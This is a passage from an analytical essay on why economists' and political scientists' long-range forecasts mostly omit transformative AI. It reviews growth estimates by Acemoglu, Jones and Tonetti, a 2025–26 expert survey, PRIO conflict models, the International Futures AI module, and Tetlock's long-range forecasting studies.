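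The text is three short paragraphs long. The signatories write that AI "may become radically more powerful over the next 10 years". They write that this could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, and much faster, with risks such as large-scale job losses and opportunities such as much higher living standards. They call on economists, policymakers and technology leaders to study transformative AI now, and to build incentives, guardrails and institutions that steer AI towards complementing people.

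The statement gives no growth rate, probability or date, apart from the ten years in which AI "may" advance. Cunningham's own argument did include a number. Lichtenberg (2026) points out in *'We are driving in the fog'* that the statement is neither a policy platform nor a set of predictions. Two people who put the chance of transformative AI at 3 percent and 80 percent could both sign it.

This vagueness helps explain how so many people could agree. Daron Acemoglu, one of the laureates who signed, is known for expecting modest effects from AI. He said he signed because the industry's pursuit of AGI is in effect a plan to push people out of meaningful work, and someone needs to redirect it. A person can hold that view without expecting explosive growth.

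The economist John Cochrane objected that policymakers would be acting "before they have any idea what they're doing", and was glad that nobody had steered the development of the steam engine. But he granted that AI might have big effects. The dispute was about whether governments should intervene early, and nobody in it argued that the probability of such effects was zero.

Even so, the statement makes transformative AI easier to discuss. An assistant professor who mentions it in a seminar can now cite sixteen Nobel laureates who think it deserves attention. The statement would be less help in defending a forecast of 20 percent growth, which none of the laureates endorsed by signing.

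### Too early to see results

If a few editors and departments control what economists value, a change of mind among them should spread quickly. By December 2026 there had been little time for that. At the average speed of the leading journals, a paper submitted on the day of the statement would be accepted in August 2028. American departments do most of their hiring once a year, starting in the autumn, so the first round since the statement is still under way and there are no figures on whether they want specialists in transformative AI. CBO published its latest baseline five months before the statement.

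The change may not be quick. Laureates can sign a statement without giving anything up, but an editor who accepts a speculative paper has to turn down a conventional one. Many editors and referees had already said in Andre and Falk's survey that they wanted riskier research, yet the journals' habits did not change. The last major change in those habits, the turn to causal methods, took decades.

Growiec would like a new journal for the subject. It would have to be mainstream and listed in the main citation indexes, so that publishing in it helped an economist's career. A stronger sign of change would be an article in one of the existing top five journals, by an economist without tenure, that estimates when transformative AI will arrive and how likely it is.

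## Economists who have considered transformative AI and expect modest effects

Many economists would say they leave transformative AI out of baseline forecasts because they have thought about advanced AI and expect it to add little to growth for the next decade or two, not because of journal or career incentives. If so, the omission is a considered judgement, and others can check it by examining the underlying calculations and assumptions about future AI.

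### Acemoglu's calculation

The best-known low estimate comes from Daron Acemoglu's *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (2025), which relies on a version of Hulten's theorem. This version implies that when a technology makes some tasks cheaper, productivity rises by roughly those tasks' share of the economy multiplied by the average cost saving.

Cunningham (2025), in *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth*, lists the numbers that went into the 2024 version. About 20 percent of American work tasks are exposed to AI, meaning that AI could do them or greatly speed them up. Firms will find it profitable to automate 23 percent of those tasks within ten years. Where they do, labour costs fall by 27 percent. Labour makes up about 57 percent of total costs, so the gain is

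0.20 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.57 = 0.0071

Acemoglu first estimated that AI would raise total factor productivity (TFP) by 0.71 percent over ten years, adding about 0.07 percentage points a year to growth. He then reduced the ten-year total to less than 0.53 percent because the early experiments had tested AI on tasks that are easy to learn, and he expects smaller savings on tasks where the right decision depends on the context.

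These inputs describe the AI of about 2023. The 20 percent comes from a study of what language models could do at the time, and the 23 percent from a study of computer vision. The calculation also leaves out new products and any effect of AI on the speed of research. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, objects that Acemoglu assumes without discussion that no new technique will go far beyond today's language models within ten years, even though such models did not exist ten years earlier.

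Better AI would raise the inputs, but the formula also limits the answer. If AI could do every task and firms found it profitable to use it for all of them, the same cost saving would raise productivity by 15 percent, or about 1.4 percent a year for a decade, and then productivity would stop rising. Hulten's theorem is also accurate only for fairly small changes. Acemoglu's calculation is a reasonable way to estimate the effects of existing AI as it spreads, but it cannot show whether transformative AI is unlikely.

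### Fourteen forecasts compared

Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel used Acemoglu's formula but chose different values from the research on each input. Their median estimate was 0.68 percentage points a year, almost ten times his.

Cunningham compared fourteen forecasts from 2023 to 2025. They include those of Acemoglu and of Aghion and Bunel, as well as forecasts by Penn Wharton, the OECD, Goldman Sachs, and the economists Baily, Brynjolfsson and Korinek. Two much higher forecasts come from Korinek and Suh and from Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI.

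| Forecast | Added growth per year | What it assumes about AI |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu, 2024 | 0.07 points | Affects 4.6 percent of tasks within ten years |
| Penn Wharton, 2025 | 0.15 points | Firms eventually automate 23 percent of exposed tasks |
| OECD, 2024 | 0.25 to 0.6 points | Cuts the cost of the tasks it helps with by 30 percent |
| Aghion and Bunel, 2024 | 0.68 to 1.3 points | Resembles electricity or the computer |
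| Goldman Sachs, 2023 | 1.5 points | Could replace up to a quarter of current work |
| Baily, Brynjolfsson and Korinek, 2023 | 2.8 points | Makes cognitive workers 30 percent more productive and speeds up innovation |
| Korinek and Suh, 2024 | 18 points | Can do all work within 20 years |
| Epoch AI, 2025 | 30 points | Can do most work within about 20 years |

The figures are not strictly comparable, because some measure TFP and others measure output or output per worker. But people still do most of the work in the forecasts below 3 points, while machines take over most or all of it in the two highest. Cunningham concluded that economists and AI researchers disagree mainly about how fast AI will improve, and much less about economics.

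### Nordhaus's tests

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), William Nordhaus, who won the Nobel prize for work on the economics of climate change, looked for early signs of a singularity in existing statistics. He uses the term for a point after which advances in computing and AI make growth accelerate sharply.

Nordhaus reasoned that a singularity could happen in two ways. If people readily buy more information goods as these get cheaper, fast-improving industries make up a growing share of the economy and raise its growth rate. Or, if computers and software readily replace workers, capital's share of income rises towards 100 percent and growth accelerates as machines build more machines. Either process should be visible in the data well before growth explodes, so Nordhaus checked whether information goods' share of spending and capital's share of income were rising, and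 whether productivity growth was accelerating. Most of the tests were negative, and he concluded that a singularity was not near.

Newer figures for capital's share of income show how such a test works. In the US private business sector, the share rose from 33 percent in 2000 to 42 percent in 2023, or about 0.4 percentage points a year. At that rate, it would reach 100 percent around 2170.

The tests assume, however, that the future will develop gradually from present trends, so they would miss a technology that has almost no effect until it becomes cheaper than workers. They are good evidence that the computers of the past few decades were not leading to explosive growth, but weaker evidence about machines that can do things those computers could not.

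### Jones's weak links

Charles Jones, the growth theorist who wrote *The A.I. Dilemma*, accepts that AI will keep improving very fast and thinks it will probably be the most transformative technology of the modern era. But Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, expects the large gains to come slowly. Kling (2026), in *AI Links, 8/21/2026*, calls this "a fairly standard economist's take".

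Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026), by the managing editor of the journal that published Jones's essay, summarises the historical part of Jones's argument. American income per person has grown by about 2 percent a year since 1870. Electricity, the car, antibiotics and the internet all arrived in that time without changing the long-run rate. An ordinary desktop computer has about 100 million times the power of the best machines of the early 1970s, but its owner's productivity has not risen in proportion.

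Jones explains this with what he calls weak links, the tasks that hold back everything else. His example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986 because rubber seals failed in the cold. In an economy, a weak link is a bottleneck for as long as only people can do it.

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, turn the idea into numbers. In their model, every task is essential, and tasks are poor substitutes for one another, with an elasticity of substitution well below one. They ask what would happen if AI made people or machines infinitely productive at tasks that account for a share s of the economy. With an elasticity of σ, output is multiplied by

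[1 / (1 − s)]^(σ/(1−σ))

They set σ at 0.3. Software is about 2 percent of the American economy, so unlimited free software would raise output by less than 1 percent. They also consider the case where AI does all cognitive work, which they put at a third of the economy. Output would then rise by about 19 percent. The results for other elasticities are very different:

| Share of the economy with infinite productivity | Output if σ = 0.3 | Output if σ = 0.5 | Output if σ = 0.75 |
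|---|---|---|---|
| 2 percent (software) | 1.01 times | 1.02 times | 1.06 times |
| 33 percent (cognitive work) | 1.19 times | 1.5 times | 3.4 times |
| 95 percent | 3.6 times | 20 times | 8,000 times |

These are one-off gains. If people always had to do the last 5 percent of tasks, growth would eventually fall to the rate at which people get better at those tasks. Jones and Tonetti suggest that for decades people will probably still care for confused patients at night, rewire old buildings and run kindergarten classes.

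### Jones and Tonetti's two futures

Jones and Tonetti also let AI speed up research. New ideas improve machines, so firms automate more tasks, including research tasks, and that automation produces more ideas. They simulate the process under two assumptions about how fast machines improve.

In the first simulation, AI continues the pattern of American business since 1950, in which machines improved at their tasks by an estimated 3.6 percentage points a year more than people did. Growth in income per person rises from 2 percent a year to only about 2.5 percent by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13 percent higher than with constant growth. The results for the first 75 years are almost the same whether or not machines can eventually do every task.

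In the second simulation, machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, where the gap was 9.5 points a year. Growth is over 6 percent by 2030 and almost 10 percent by 2040. Income becomes infinite before 2060 unless people remain necessary for some essential tasks. Infinite income is impossible, but the result shows that nothing in the model stops growth from accelerating once machines can do everything.

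The second simulation shows a large effect, with growth of almost 10 percent a year, enough to double income in little more than seven years. Jones and Tonetti call the two cases extremes, expect reality to be a mixture, and give no probabilities. A forecaster who cites them to justify leaving out transformative AI has to explain why only the first case deserves any weight. One possible reason is that the second simulation starts in 2020 with growth of 4.2 percent, far above actual U.S. growth since then. It would have to start later to be realistic.

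The numbers are also fragile. To measure past automation, Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT which tasks people had stopped doing in each industry and when, a step they call "heroic". If the true pace of automation was half of ChatGPT's estimate, the 3.6-point gap between machines and people shrinks to 0.1. The results have changed between drafts too. In the abstract that appeared in Marginal Revolution's *Past Automation and Future A.I* (2026), machines improved by at least 5 points a year more than people, and a month later the figure was 3. Jones and Tonetti warn in the March 2026 draft that the numbers may change again.

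### What economists forecast when asked

A few well-known models may not represent economists' views. The best evidence on what a larger group thinks is *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* by Karger and colleagues, who surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts from companies and policy institutes, 38 superforecasters (people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments) and 401 members of the public between October 2025 and February 2026.

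The survey took eight hours on average. It described three scenarios for what AI might be able to do by 2030, and an ability counted only if AI was as cheap and reliable as a person. With slow progress, AI writes literature reviews like a good doctoral student and does half of the freelance software jobs that take an expert a day. With moderate progress, it does almost all such jobs that take up to five days, and robotaxis can drive wherever people can. With rapid progress, AI finishes years of research in months or days and outperforms all freelance programmers, paralegals and clerks, and robots can help in any home or factory.

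Economists gave slow progress an average probability of 38.6 percent, moderate progress 47.4 percent and rapid progress 14.0 percent. Superforecasters gave the rapid case 12.6 percent and the public 18.1 percent. The median forecasts for annual GDP growth were:

| Group | 2025–29, overall | 2025–29, rapid case | 2045–49, overall | 2045–49, rapid case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5 percent | 3.3 percent | 2.5 percent | 3.5 percent |
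| AI experts | 2.5 percent | 3.7 percent | 3.0 percent | 5.3 percent |
| Superforecasters | 2.5 percent | 3.7 percent | 2.5 percent | 4.0 percent |
| Public | 2.4 percent | 3.5 percent | 2.8 percent | 4.5 percent |

Economists forecast that the American economy would be 25 percent larger in 2050 with rapid AI progress than in their overall forecast. They also expected the share of adults in the labour force to drop from about 62 to 55 percent, and Karger and colleagues attribute about half of that drop, or 10 million jobs, to AI. Labour's share of output would fall from 55 to 45 percent, and the richest tenth of households would own 80 percent of all wealth. Median household income would still rise after inflation, from about $81,000 in 2023 to $100,000 in 2050. These are large changes, but the United States has seen growth and inequality on this scale before.

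Economists were much less certain about the rapid case than about their overall forecast. Their typical 80 percent confidence range for growth in the late 2040s was 1 to 7 percent.

Of the six policies in the survey, economists most favoured retraining displaced workers, which 71.8 percent supported. Only 13.7 percent supported a guaranteed government job for anyone who wanted one, compared with 57.1 percent of the public. These preferences are consistent with expecting that most people will still need to work and that jobs will be available for them.

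In written comments, economists most often explained their growth forecasts by saying that technologies take time to spread. Electricity, cars and personal computers all took decades to raise productivity. Karger and colleagues report that economists also expected ageing, lower immigration and trade wars to offset some of the gain, and shortages of chips, power and data centres to limit firms' use of AI. Several doubted that a rich country could sustain double-digit growth, since none has.

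The survey is good evidence that many economists would keep their forecasts modest even after thinking carefully about very capable AI. But only 147 of the 4,866 economists and AI experts contacted completed it, and some of those were later excluded. The economists who answered were younger and more often European than those invited. Karger and colleagues found that adjusting for experience and region made little difference, but they could not adjust for interest in the subject. They also suspect that the survey's charts of past growth may have kept forecasts too close to the historical record.

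### Is the disagreement about AI or about economics?

In *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth*, Cunningham wrote that "The disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics." Karger and colleagues tested this with a variance decomposition, which divides the total spread of the forecasts into parts with different sources. They fitted a probability distribution to each economist's answers and combined the distributions. For GDP growth, the parts were:

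| Source of the spread in economists' forecasts | 2030 | 2050 |
|---|---|---|
| Each economist's own uncertainty about growth within a scenario | 78.7 percent | 75.3 percent |
| Disagreement between economists about growth within a scenario | 16.1 percent | 19.4 percent |
| Differences between scenarios in the growth that each economist expects | 4.9 percent | 5.0 percent |
| Disagreement between economists about how likely the scenarios are | 0.3 percent | 0.3 percent |

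Most of the spread in economists' forecasts reflects uncertainty rather than disagreement. The small part that is disagreement is nearly all about how fast the economy would grow in a given scenario, not which scenario will happen. Karger and colleagues conclude that, contrary to Cunningham, economists disagree mainly about the economic effects of capable AI.

Comparing the two groups supports the same conclusion. AI experts gave moderate or rapid progress a combined probability of 62 percent, almost the same as economists' 61 percent. But they expected growth of 5.3 percent in the late 2040s if progress is rapid, while economists expected 3.5 percent.

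Despite the 0.3 percent figure, economists disagree about how likely rapid AI progress is. The middle half of them gave it probabilities from 6.7 to 20 percent. This disagreement has little effect on their growth forecasts because they expect growth of 3.3 percent with rapid progress and 2.6 percent with moderate progress. Moving 13 percentage points of probability from one to the other changes expected growth by only 0.09 points. If they thought rapid progress would raise growth by 20 points, the same shift would change expected growth by 2.7 points. The decomposition therefore depends on economists' belief that AI's abilities matter little for growth, and cannot show whether that belief is right.

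The scenarios are also broad. Two economists who both imagine "rapid progress" may be imagining different AI capabilities, and the decomposition would count this as a disagreement about economics. Karger and colleagues acknowledge the problem but think it is small, because the written comments suggest that people understood the scenarios in similar ways. The problem is probably worse for the 2050 forecasts, since the scenarios stop at 2030 and the economists have to make their own assumptions about the next twenty years of AI progress.

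Cunningham also compared different evidence, published forecasts that range from 0.07 to 30 points of added growth. The highest forecasts assume machines that can do nearly all work, which most economists in the survey probably did not picture. Karger and colleagues also capped growth at 10 percent in the combined distributions, so their analysis could not fully reflect the views of anyone who expected explosive growth. So Cunningham could be right about why published forecasts differ so much, and Karger and colleagues could be right about why economists disagree with one another.

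### Taking AGI literally

Cunningham returned to the question in April 2026 in a draft essay, *Taking AGI Literally*. Cunningham admits to having worked on the economics of AI for two years without really asking what would happen if computers could do everything people do, including physical tasks through robots.

Suppose the United States has 100 million such systems, each equal to one worker, and their number doubles every year. The country's effective labour force then roughly doubles every year too. In the standard growth formula, with two-thirds of income going to labour, doubling the labour force multiplies output by 2^(2/3), a rise of 59 percent that year. Cunningham's draft puts the rise at a third. As investment catches up, output comes close to doubling every year, until land, energy or minerals run short.

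Cunningham then answers the economists' main objections:

- **Slow adoption.** Suppose the economy takes 20 years to close half the gap between actual and possible output. After five years of doubling, possible output is 32 times its starting level. Closing just 3.5 percent of that gap each year is enough to more than double actual output.
- **Bottlenecks.** If some essential task still needs a person, then AI cannot yet do everything, and AGI in this sense has not arrived. In Cunningham's view, Jones and Tonetti get small effects because their model puts full automation decades away, and Cunningham would like to know why they are so confident about that.
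- **A preference for human service.** People may always want human teachers or therapists. That would keep some income flowing to workers, but everything else could still grow explosively.
- **Effects in both directions.** Some people have said that their growth forecasts are moderate because AGI could either raise or lower GDP. Cunningham replies that their ranges should then be much wider, and that even the low end of the range was higher with rapid progress. For 2030, the economists' typical low figure was 1.2 percent in the rapid case and 1.0 percent overall.

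The argument is conditional, and the speed of the change it predicts depends on its assumptions. The figure of 100 million is a projection of how many top-end AI chips will exist in 2030. Chips alone cannot do physical work such as plumbing, which would also require robots that factories would first have to build. But the argument shows that modest forecasts need a claim about technology as well as one about economics. Either it will be a long time before AI can do everything, or something will stop firms from producing enough of it.

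### Capital, labour and AGI

Steven Byrnes thinks economists have trouble even imagining AGI because the terms "labour" and "capital" come with assumptions that AGI would break. He defines AGI as a combination of chips, software, electricity and robots that can do what ambitious adults do, such as starting companies, doing research and learning new skills.

AGI systems could always find new things to do, as people can, so their work would not lose its value as their number grew. They would also get cheaper as factories made more of them, as manufactured goods do. Ordinary markets stabilize because each has only one of these properties. Manufacturers cannot produce more workers when wages are high, and people eventually have enough of any one product. With AGI, high profits would lead firms to build more systems, which would lower costs and make it profitable to build still more.

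Economists can reply that growth theorists know such feedback well. Jones and Tonetti include a version of it, and in their faster case it leads to explosive growth. Economists can also point out that chips and power stations take years to build, so the slowest step would set the pace. Tyler Cowen, an economist who expects AI's economic effects to come slowly, has described AI as partly more labour, partly more capital and partly higher productivity.

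Byrnes accepts that economists can reasonably doubt that AGI will arrive soon, and objects mainly to those who never consider it. That objection doesn't apply to Jones, though it does apply to a forecast like Acemoglu's if people use it to estimate what AI in general will do.

Byrnes also argues that a cheap technology can change daily life enormously while adding little to GDP, especially if regulation keeps other industries expensive. So even if forecasts of modest growth are accurate, AI could still change a great deal.

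### Coey's objections to the bottleneck model

In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) accepts Jones and Tonetti's model as an account of past automation but doubts that it describes AI. A growth economist would have recognised every part of the model ten years ago.

In the model, new ideas improve machines by the same proportion at every task. Coey points out that companies have the most to gain from removing bottlenecks, so they would direct research at them. The model also treats all ideas as one stock, so it cannot represent AI that specifically improves AI. And it assumes that discovery will work as it did in the past, although AI may help scientists choose better experiments and combine earlier findings.

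Coey would also add "digital workers" as a separate input that companies can increase by investing in AI. This may matter less than it seems, because a digital worker would be a very good machine, and in the model machines can already fully replace people at any task they are good enough to do. Coey's point about directed research is more important, because it concerns how soon such machines could do the last few tasks.

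Finally, Coey suggests that people and machines may do bottleneck tasks together, in which case better machines would also make the remaining workers more productive. In Jones and Tonetti's model, a better computer does not make people better at the tasks they do without machines.

Coey offers no numbers and concedes that rebutting a model requires an alternative model. In *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), the blogger Bayesian Investor does give a number. After hearing a talk by Jones, he or she predicted growth of at least 30 percent by 2040, because automation would come earlier than Jones was willing to imagine. Jones and Tonetti can answer that their faster case already allows for a sharp break with the past. Neither they nor their critics have evidence on which tasks will resist automation longest.

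### Since the survey

AI has advanced a great deal since the survey closed in February 2026. By December, AI systems often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they had solved mathematical problems that had been open for decades. In software and mathematics, this progress matches or exceeds what the slow scenario described for 2030. The rapid scenario also requires capable robots, and solving mathematical problems doesn't show how capable robots are.

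Some evidence suggests that faster progress changes economists' views of AI more than their views of growth. Karger and colleagues compared their results with those of a separate panel of experts surveyed in February 2026. The panel gave rapid progress a higher probability but made about the same economic forecasts. One would expect this if people think rapid progress adds only a percentage point to growth.

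No one appears to have surveyed the same economists twice, so evidence of changed minds comes from individuals, most clearly Cunningham. Acemoglu signed the July 2026 statement on transformative AI, but his reasons did not require him to expect faster growth. In his essay published that summer, Jones still expected the large gains to take decades.

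## Long-range forecasting in political science

Economists publish growth paths to 2050 and beyond, but political scientists seldom forecast anything decades ahead. Most explain events that have already happened, such as why a civil war broke out or why one democracy survived and its neighbour did not. Some have long wanted the field to forecast more. Ward, Metternich and colleagues (2013) argued in *Learning from the Past and Stepping into the Future* that forecasting models would help governments and advance the science. Gleditsch (2022) also discussed the role of prediction in *One without the Other?*, a presidential address to the International Studies Association.

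The few long-range forecasting systems rely on assumptions about growth and technology that leave out transformative AI, so their political forecasts leave it out too.

### Conflict forecasts to 2050 and 2100

In 2011 Håvard Hegre and others at the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO) forecast the chance of internal armed conflict, meaning fighting between a government and rebels, for every country and every year to 2050. *Predicting Armed Conflict, 2010–2050* (Hegre, Karlsen and colleagues, 2013) describes the model. Each year a country is in one of three states, which are no conflict, minor conflict and major conflict. Each state gets a score, V, and, as in McFadden's forecast of rail passengers, its probability is e^V divided by the sum of e^V over all three states. The scores depend on population, infant mortality, age structure, education, oil dependence, ethnic divisions, and conflict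 in the country's recent past and among its neighbours. Hegre and colleagues estimated the weight of each factor from records for 1970 to 2009.

In an invented example, a peaceful country scores 0 for no conflict, −3.5 for minor conflict and −5 for major conflict. Its chance of some conflict next year is about 4 percent. If a minor conflict is already under way, the scores might be 0, 1 and −1, which gives a 76 percent chance that fighting continues.

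To look further ahead, a computer draws a random outcome for each country from these chances. It then recalculates the scores for the following year, because a new war makes further war more likely in that country and its neighbors. It repeats these steps for each year to 2050, then runs the simulation many more times. The forecast for a country in a given year is the share of runs in which it is at war that year.

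The model is used mainly to forecast conflict. Its figures for future population, infant mortality and education come from projections by the United Nations and the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis, a research institute in Austria. Infant mortality is the measure of poverty, according to PRIO's *Conflict Prediction*. Expected progress against poverty is therefore a direct input to the conflict forecast, in which the share of countries with internal conflict falls from about 15 percent in 2009 to 7 percent in 2050. In *Peace on Earth?*, Hegre and Nygård (2014) concluded from such trends that the world should keep growing more peaceful.

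The model, estimated on data from 1970 to 2000, did well at predicting conflict in 2007–09. If a probability above 30 percent counts as a prediction of conflict, it correctly predicted 79 percent of the conflicts and wrongly predicted conflict in only 8.5 percent of the peaceful cases. In a world of 160 countries with 24 in conflict, it would identify 19 of the 24 and raise about 12 false alarms.

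*Can We Predict Armed Conflict?* (Hegre, Nygård and Landsverk, 2021) later compared the published forecasts with what happened from 2010 to 2018. According to PRIO's *Can We Predict Civil War?*, the model missed the 2011 wars in Libya and Syria but correctly predicted a conflict in Burkina Faso in 2015 and the end of the one in Sri Lanka. PRIO concludes that civil war can be predicted. But the 2013 article had forecast an especially strong decline in conflict in western Asia and North Africa, the region that includes Libya and Syria. The general decline it forecast has not happened so far either. The Uppsala Conflict Data Program counted 61 armed conflicts involving a state in 2024, the most since 1946.

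Hegre, Buhaug and colleagues (2016), in *Forecasting Civil Conflict along the Shared Socioeconomic Pathways*, extended the horizon to 2100, with estimates based on data from 1960 to 2013. They found that conflict declines most under the pathways with heavy investment in development, especially in the poorest countries. Growth lowers the risk of conflict in this model, and the growth figures come from the pathways, whose storylines do not include transformative AI. Political scientists who use the pathways therefore leave out transformative AI too, without having to take a view on it. Conigliani, Costantini and colleagues (2024), in *Forecasting the climate-conflict risk in Africa along climate-related scenarios*, rely on the same pathways.

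Political scientists can correct the growth figures they import. *The ‘conflict trap’ reduces economic growth in the shared socioeconomic pathways* (Petrova, Olafsdottir and colleagues, 2023) simulates conflict and growth together and argues that the pathways are too optimistic about income because they ignore the damage done by war.

Adding transformative AI would be harder. Entering growth of 10 percent a year would probably make the model forecast less conflict, because richer countries have had fewer civil wars. But most of those countries grew rich with workers who earned wages and paid taxes. If the income from AI went to a few owners or directly to the state, oil-dependent countries might be a better comparison, and Hegre's first model treats oil dependence as a separate influence on conflict. The forecaster would have to choose between the two comparisons before running the model.

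### International Futures

Barry Hughes created International Futures (IFs), which the Pardee Center at the University of Denver maintains. It links models of population, the economy, education, health, energy, government and relations between states for 188 countries, year by year to 2100. The Pardee Center's work has informed the US National Intelligence Council, the European Union and the African Union, according to the Posner Center's *Modeling The Future*.

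Most models of this type take population and GDP from the Shared Socioeconomic Pathways, but IFs calculates its own, according to *Model Documentation* from the IAMC, a consortium of groups that build such models. IFs still takes one crucial number, the pace of technology in the United States, from outside the model.

Hughes (2015), in *IFs Economic Model Documentation*, uses the familiar growth-accounting formula for each of six sectors. Productivity growth is the sum of five parts:

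TFP growth = base rate + human capital + social capital + physical capital + knowledge

The base rate of productivity growth is the assumed US rate plus a bonus for catching up, which is largest for middle-income countries. Most of the other terms compare a country with what is normal at its level of income, according to the Pardee Center's *The Production Function*. For example, if adults have nine years of schooling where seven would be normal, and each extra year adds a hypothetical 0.1 percentage points, productivity grows 0.2 points faster. Less corruption and conflict also raise productivity, so politics affects growth as well as being affected by it.

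The modellers think of development as many changes that reinforce one another, so the program scales down any of the formula's four capital terms that becomes very large. This is sensible for a country that suddenly doubles its research budget, but it also limits how far a surge in AI research could raise growth through the knowledge term. A user who wants to model explosive growth has to add it to the base rate by hand.

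Users of the International Futures (IFs) model have mostly explored topics other than AI. The Institute for Security Studies, an African research organisation, uses IFs for forecasts to 2043. The institute's *Combined scenario* brings together eight sector scenarios, on subjects such as farming, trade and governance, and none is about AI.

### The AI module

International Futures (IFs) has an AI module, which is unusual among long-range models. Scott, Solórzano and colleagues (2017), in *Modeling Artificial Intelligence and Exploring its Impact*, scored six areas from 0 to 10: machine learning, computer vision, language, robotics, reasoning, and the Internet of Things. The scores start in 2015, with machine learning and vision at 3 and reasoning, the slowest to improve, at 1. General AI appears once reasoning reaches 5 and the other five areas reach 10. From then on the module tracks a "machine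 IQ", which starts near 60.

In the IFs baseline, the Current Path, the first general AI arrives around 2040, AI of average human intelligence between 2046 and 2050, and superintelligence near the end of the century. Users can change the speed of AI progress, and at twice the baseline speed, general AI arrives around 2030.

In the 2017 version, none of this affected the rest of the model. Superintelligence could arrive without changing the forecasts for growth, jobs, tax revenue or the balance of power. Scott and colleagues wrote that the index did not yet have "forward linkages" and that the Current Path assumes no major paradigm shifts.

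The Pardee Center's modelers already expected AGI by mid-century and thought AI would have large effects. They proposed linking it to productivity, jobs and trade in their model, but each link needed a carefully calibrated elasticity, and estimates of AI's effect on productivity varied widely. Economists face the same data problem. The center announced in *Pardee Explores Methods for Forecasting Artificial Intelligence* that it would keep developing its AI forecasts, but its *Model Documentation* list, which has entries up to November 2025, includes no paper on AI.

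The timetable was also too slow. A language score of 10 requires automatic transcription and translation with about 95 percent accuracy, and complex conversation on subjects the system was not specially trained for. In the baseline, scores do not reach 9 or 10 until around 2050, but AI systems could already do these things by 2026.

### Tetlock's experts

Political scientists have a defensible reason to avoid forecasts for 2050. Philip Tetlock's book *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) tested forecasts of one to five years and found that specialists struggled to do better than experts from other fields, and to beat simple extrapolation on changes of leader, policy and the economy. *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) says some reviewers exaggerated these findings when they concluded that experts were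 no better than chimpanzees throwing darts. It also points out that the book had no results for longer periods.

Tetlock asked 13 people in 1988 and 34 in 1997 how likely various countries were to declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. The second group also forecast border changes and secessions. Participants gave probabilities in steps of 10 percentage points and spent roughly a minute on each country. The 25-year forecasts from 1997 could be checked by 2022.

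The main measure of accuracy is the Brier score, (f − x)², where f is the forecast probability and x is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A perfect forecast scores 0, and always answering "50 percent" scores 0.25. The results, averaged over all three horizons, were:

| | Nuclear status: experts | Nuclear status: others | Borders: experts | Borders: others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average Brier score | 0.034 | 0.057 | 0.097 | 0.092 |
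| Forecasts above 50 percent that proved wrong | 23 percent | 45 percent | 24 percent | 27 percent |

Specialists on nuclear weapons made clearly better forecasts than other forecasters, even 25 years ahead. Specialists on borders and secession did not, and accuracy on those questions fell two and a half times as fast with forecast length as it did on nuclear questions. Tetlock and colleagues warn against reading much into such a small study. They chose slow-moving subjects to give the forecasters a chance of being accurate.

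These findings are discouraging for anyone forecasting politics in 2050. Even with the right questions, expertise helped on one subject but not the other, and forecasters had to wait 25 years to find out. Open Philanthropy notes that many old long-range forecasts are too vague to score, or concern quantities that agencies may no longer measure reliably.

But a baseline that assumes no break is also a long-range forecast, and the border questions allow a rough test of it. Nine of the 40 possible changes happened within 25 years. Someone who gave each change a probability of zero would have scored 0.225. Someone who knew the overall frequency and always answered 22.5 percent would have scored 0.174. The actual forecasters scored about 0.15, so the forecast of no change had the worst score of the three. The comparison is a little unfair to forecasts of continuity, since Tetlock had picked places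 where trouble was plausible. A forecast of no change would look much better on a list that included Norway and Fiji.

A second scoring rule penalizes mistaken certainty more heavily. When an event happens, the penalty is −ln(f), which grows without limit as the forecast probability f approaches zero. Because 65 percent of answers were zero, Tetlock and colleagues had to replace zeros with 1 percent before calculating usable scores. A baseline that gives transformative AI zero probability would need the same adjustment.

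Forecasters also tended to raise their probabilities too little as the horizon grew. If an event has an independent 1 percent chance of happening each year, the chance that it happens within 25 years is

1 − 0.99²⁵ = 22 percent

Most people who gave an event at least a 10 percent chance in the first five years gave it a lower chance over 10 and 25 years than this formula implies. Someone who considers a break in the trend unlikely in any one year may similarly underestimate the chance of one by 2050.

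In 1997 the nuclear experts put the chance that someone would use nuclear weapons in combat within 25 years at 11 percent, and the other forecasters put it at 18 percent. The experts scored better because it did not happen, but if a nuclear war had broken out, they would have scored worse than the people they otherwise beat. A forecaster's success on ordinary questions, such as those about elections or borders, is therefore little evidence that the forecaster is right to dismiss or to expect an unprecedented event like transformative AI.

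### Causal designs and large questions

Political science also turned to causal identification, somewhat later than economics. Carolina Torreblanca, William Dinneen, Guy Grossman and Yiqing Xu used language models to classify about 90,000 articles published in 156 political science journals between 2003 and 2023. They found that studies with a causal design became more common, especially in the top journals, and that survey experiments accounted for most of the increase.

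In a survey experiment, researchers give randomly chosen groups different information or questions and compare their answers. This can show whether reading about job losses makes people want higher unemployment benefits, but not what a government would do if most voters no longer had jobs.

Political scientists disagree about whether the turn has pushed out larger questions. John Huber worried in 2013 that scholars would neglect important questions that lack a clean research design. Cyrus Samii replied to such critics in 2016 that the older regressions often gave results that were neither causal nor as general as they looked. Both can be right, because a question can be important even if existing studies of it are weak.

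The causal turn explains at most part of the lack of long-range forecasts. Such forecasts were already rare before it, and *International Studies Quarterly*, a leading journal, published both Hegre's forecast to 2050 and the later check on its accuracy. Referees in political science will evidently accept a mid-century forecast if it comes with an estimated model and a test on past data, but there are no past cases of transformative AI to use in such a test.

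### Research on automation and voters

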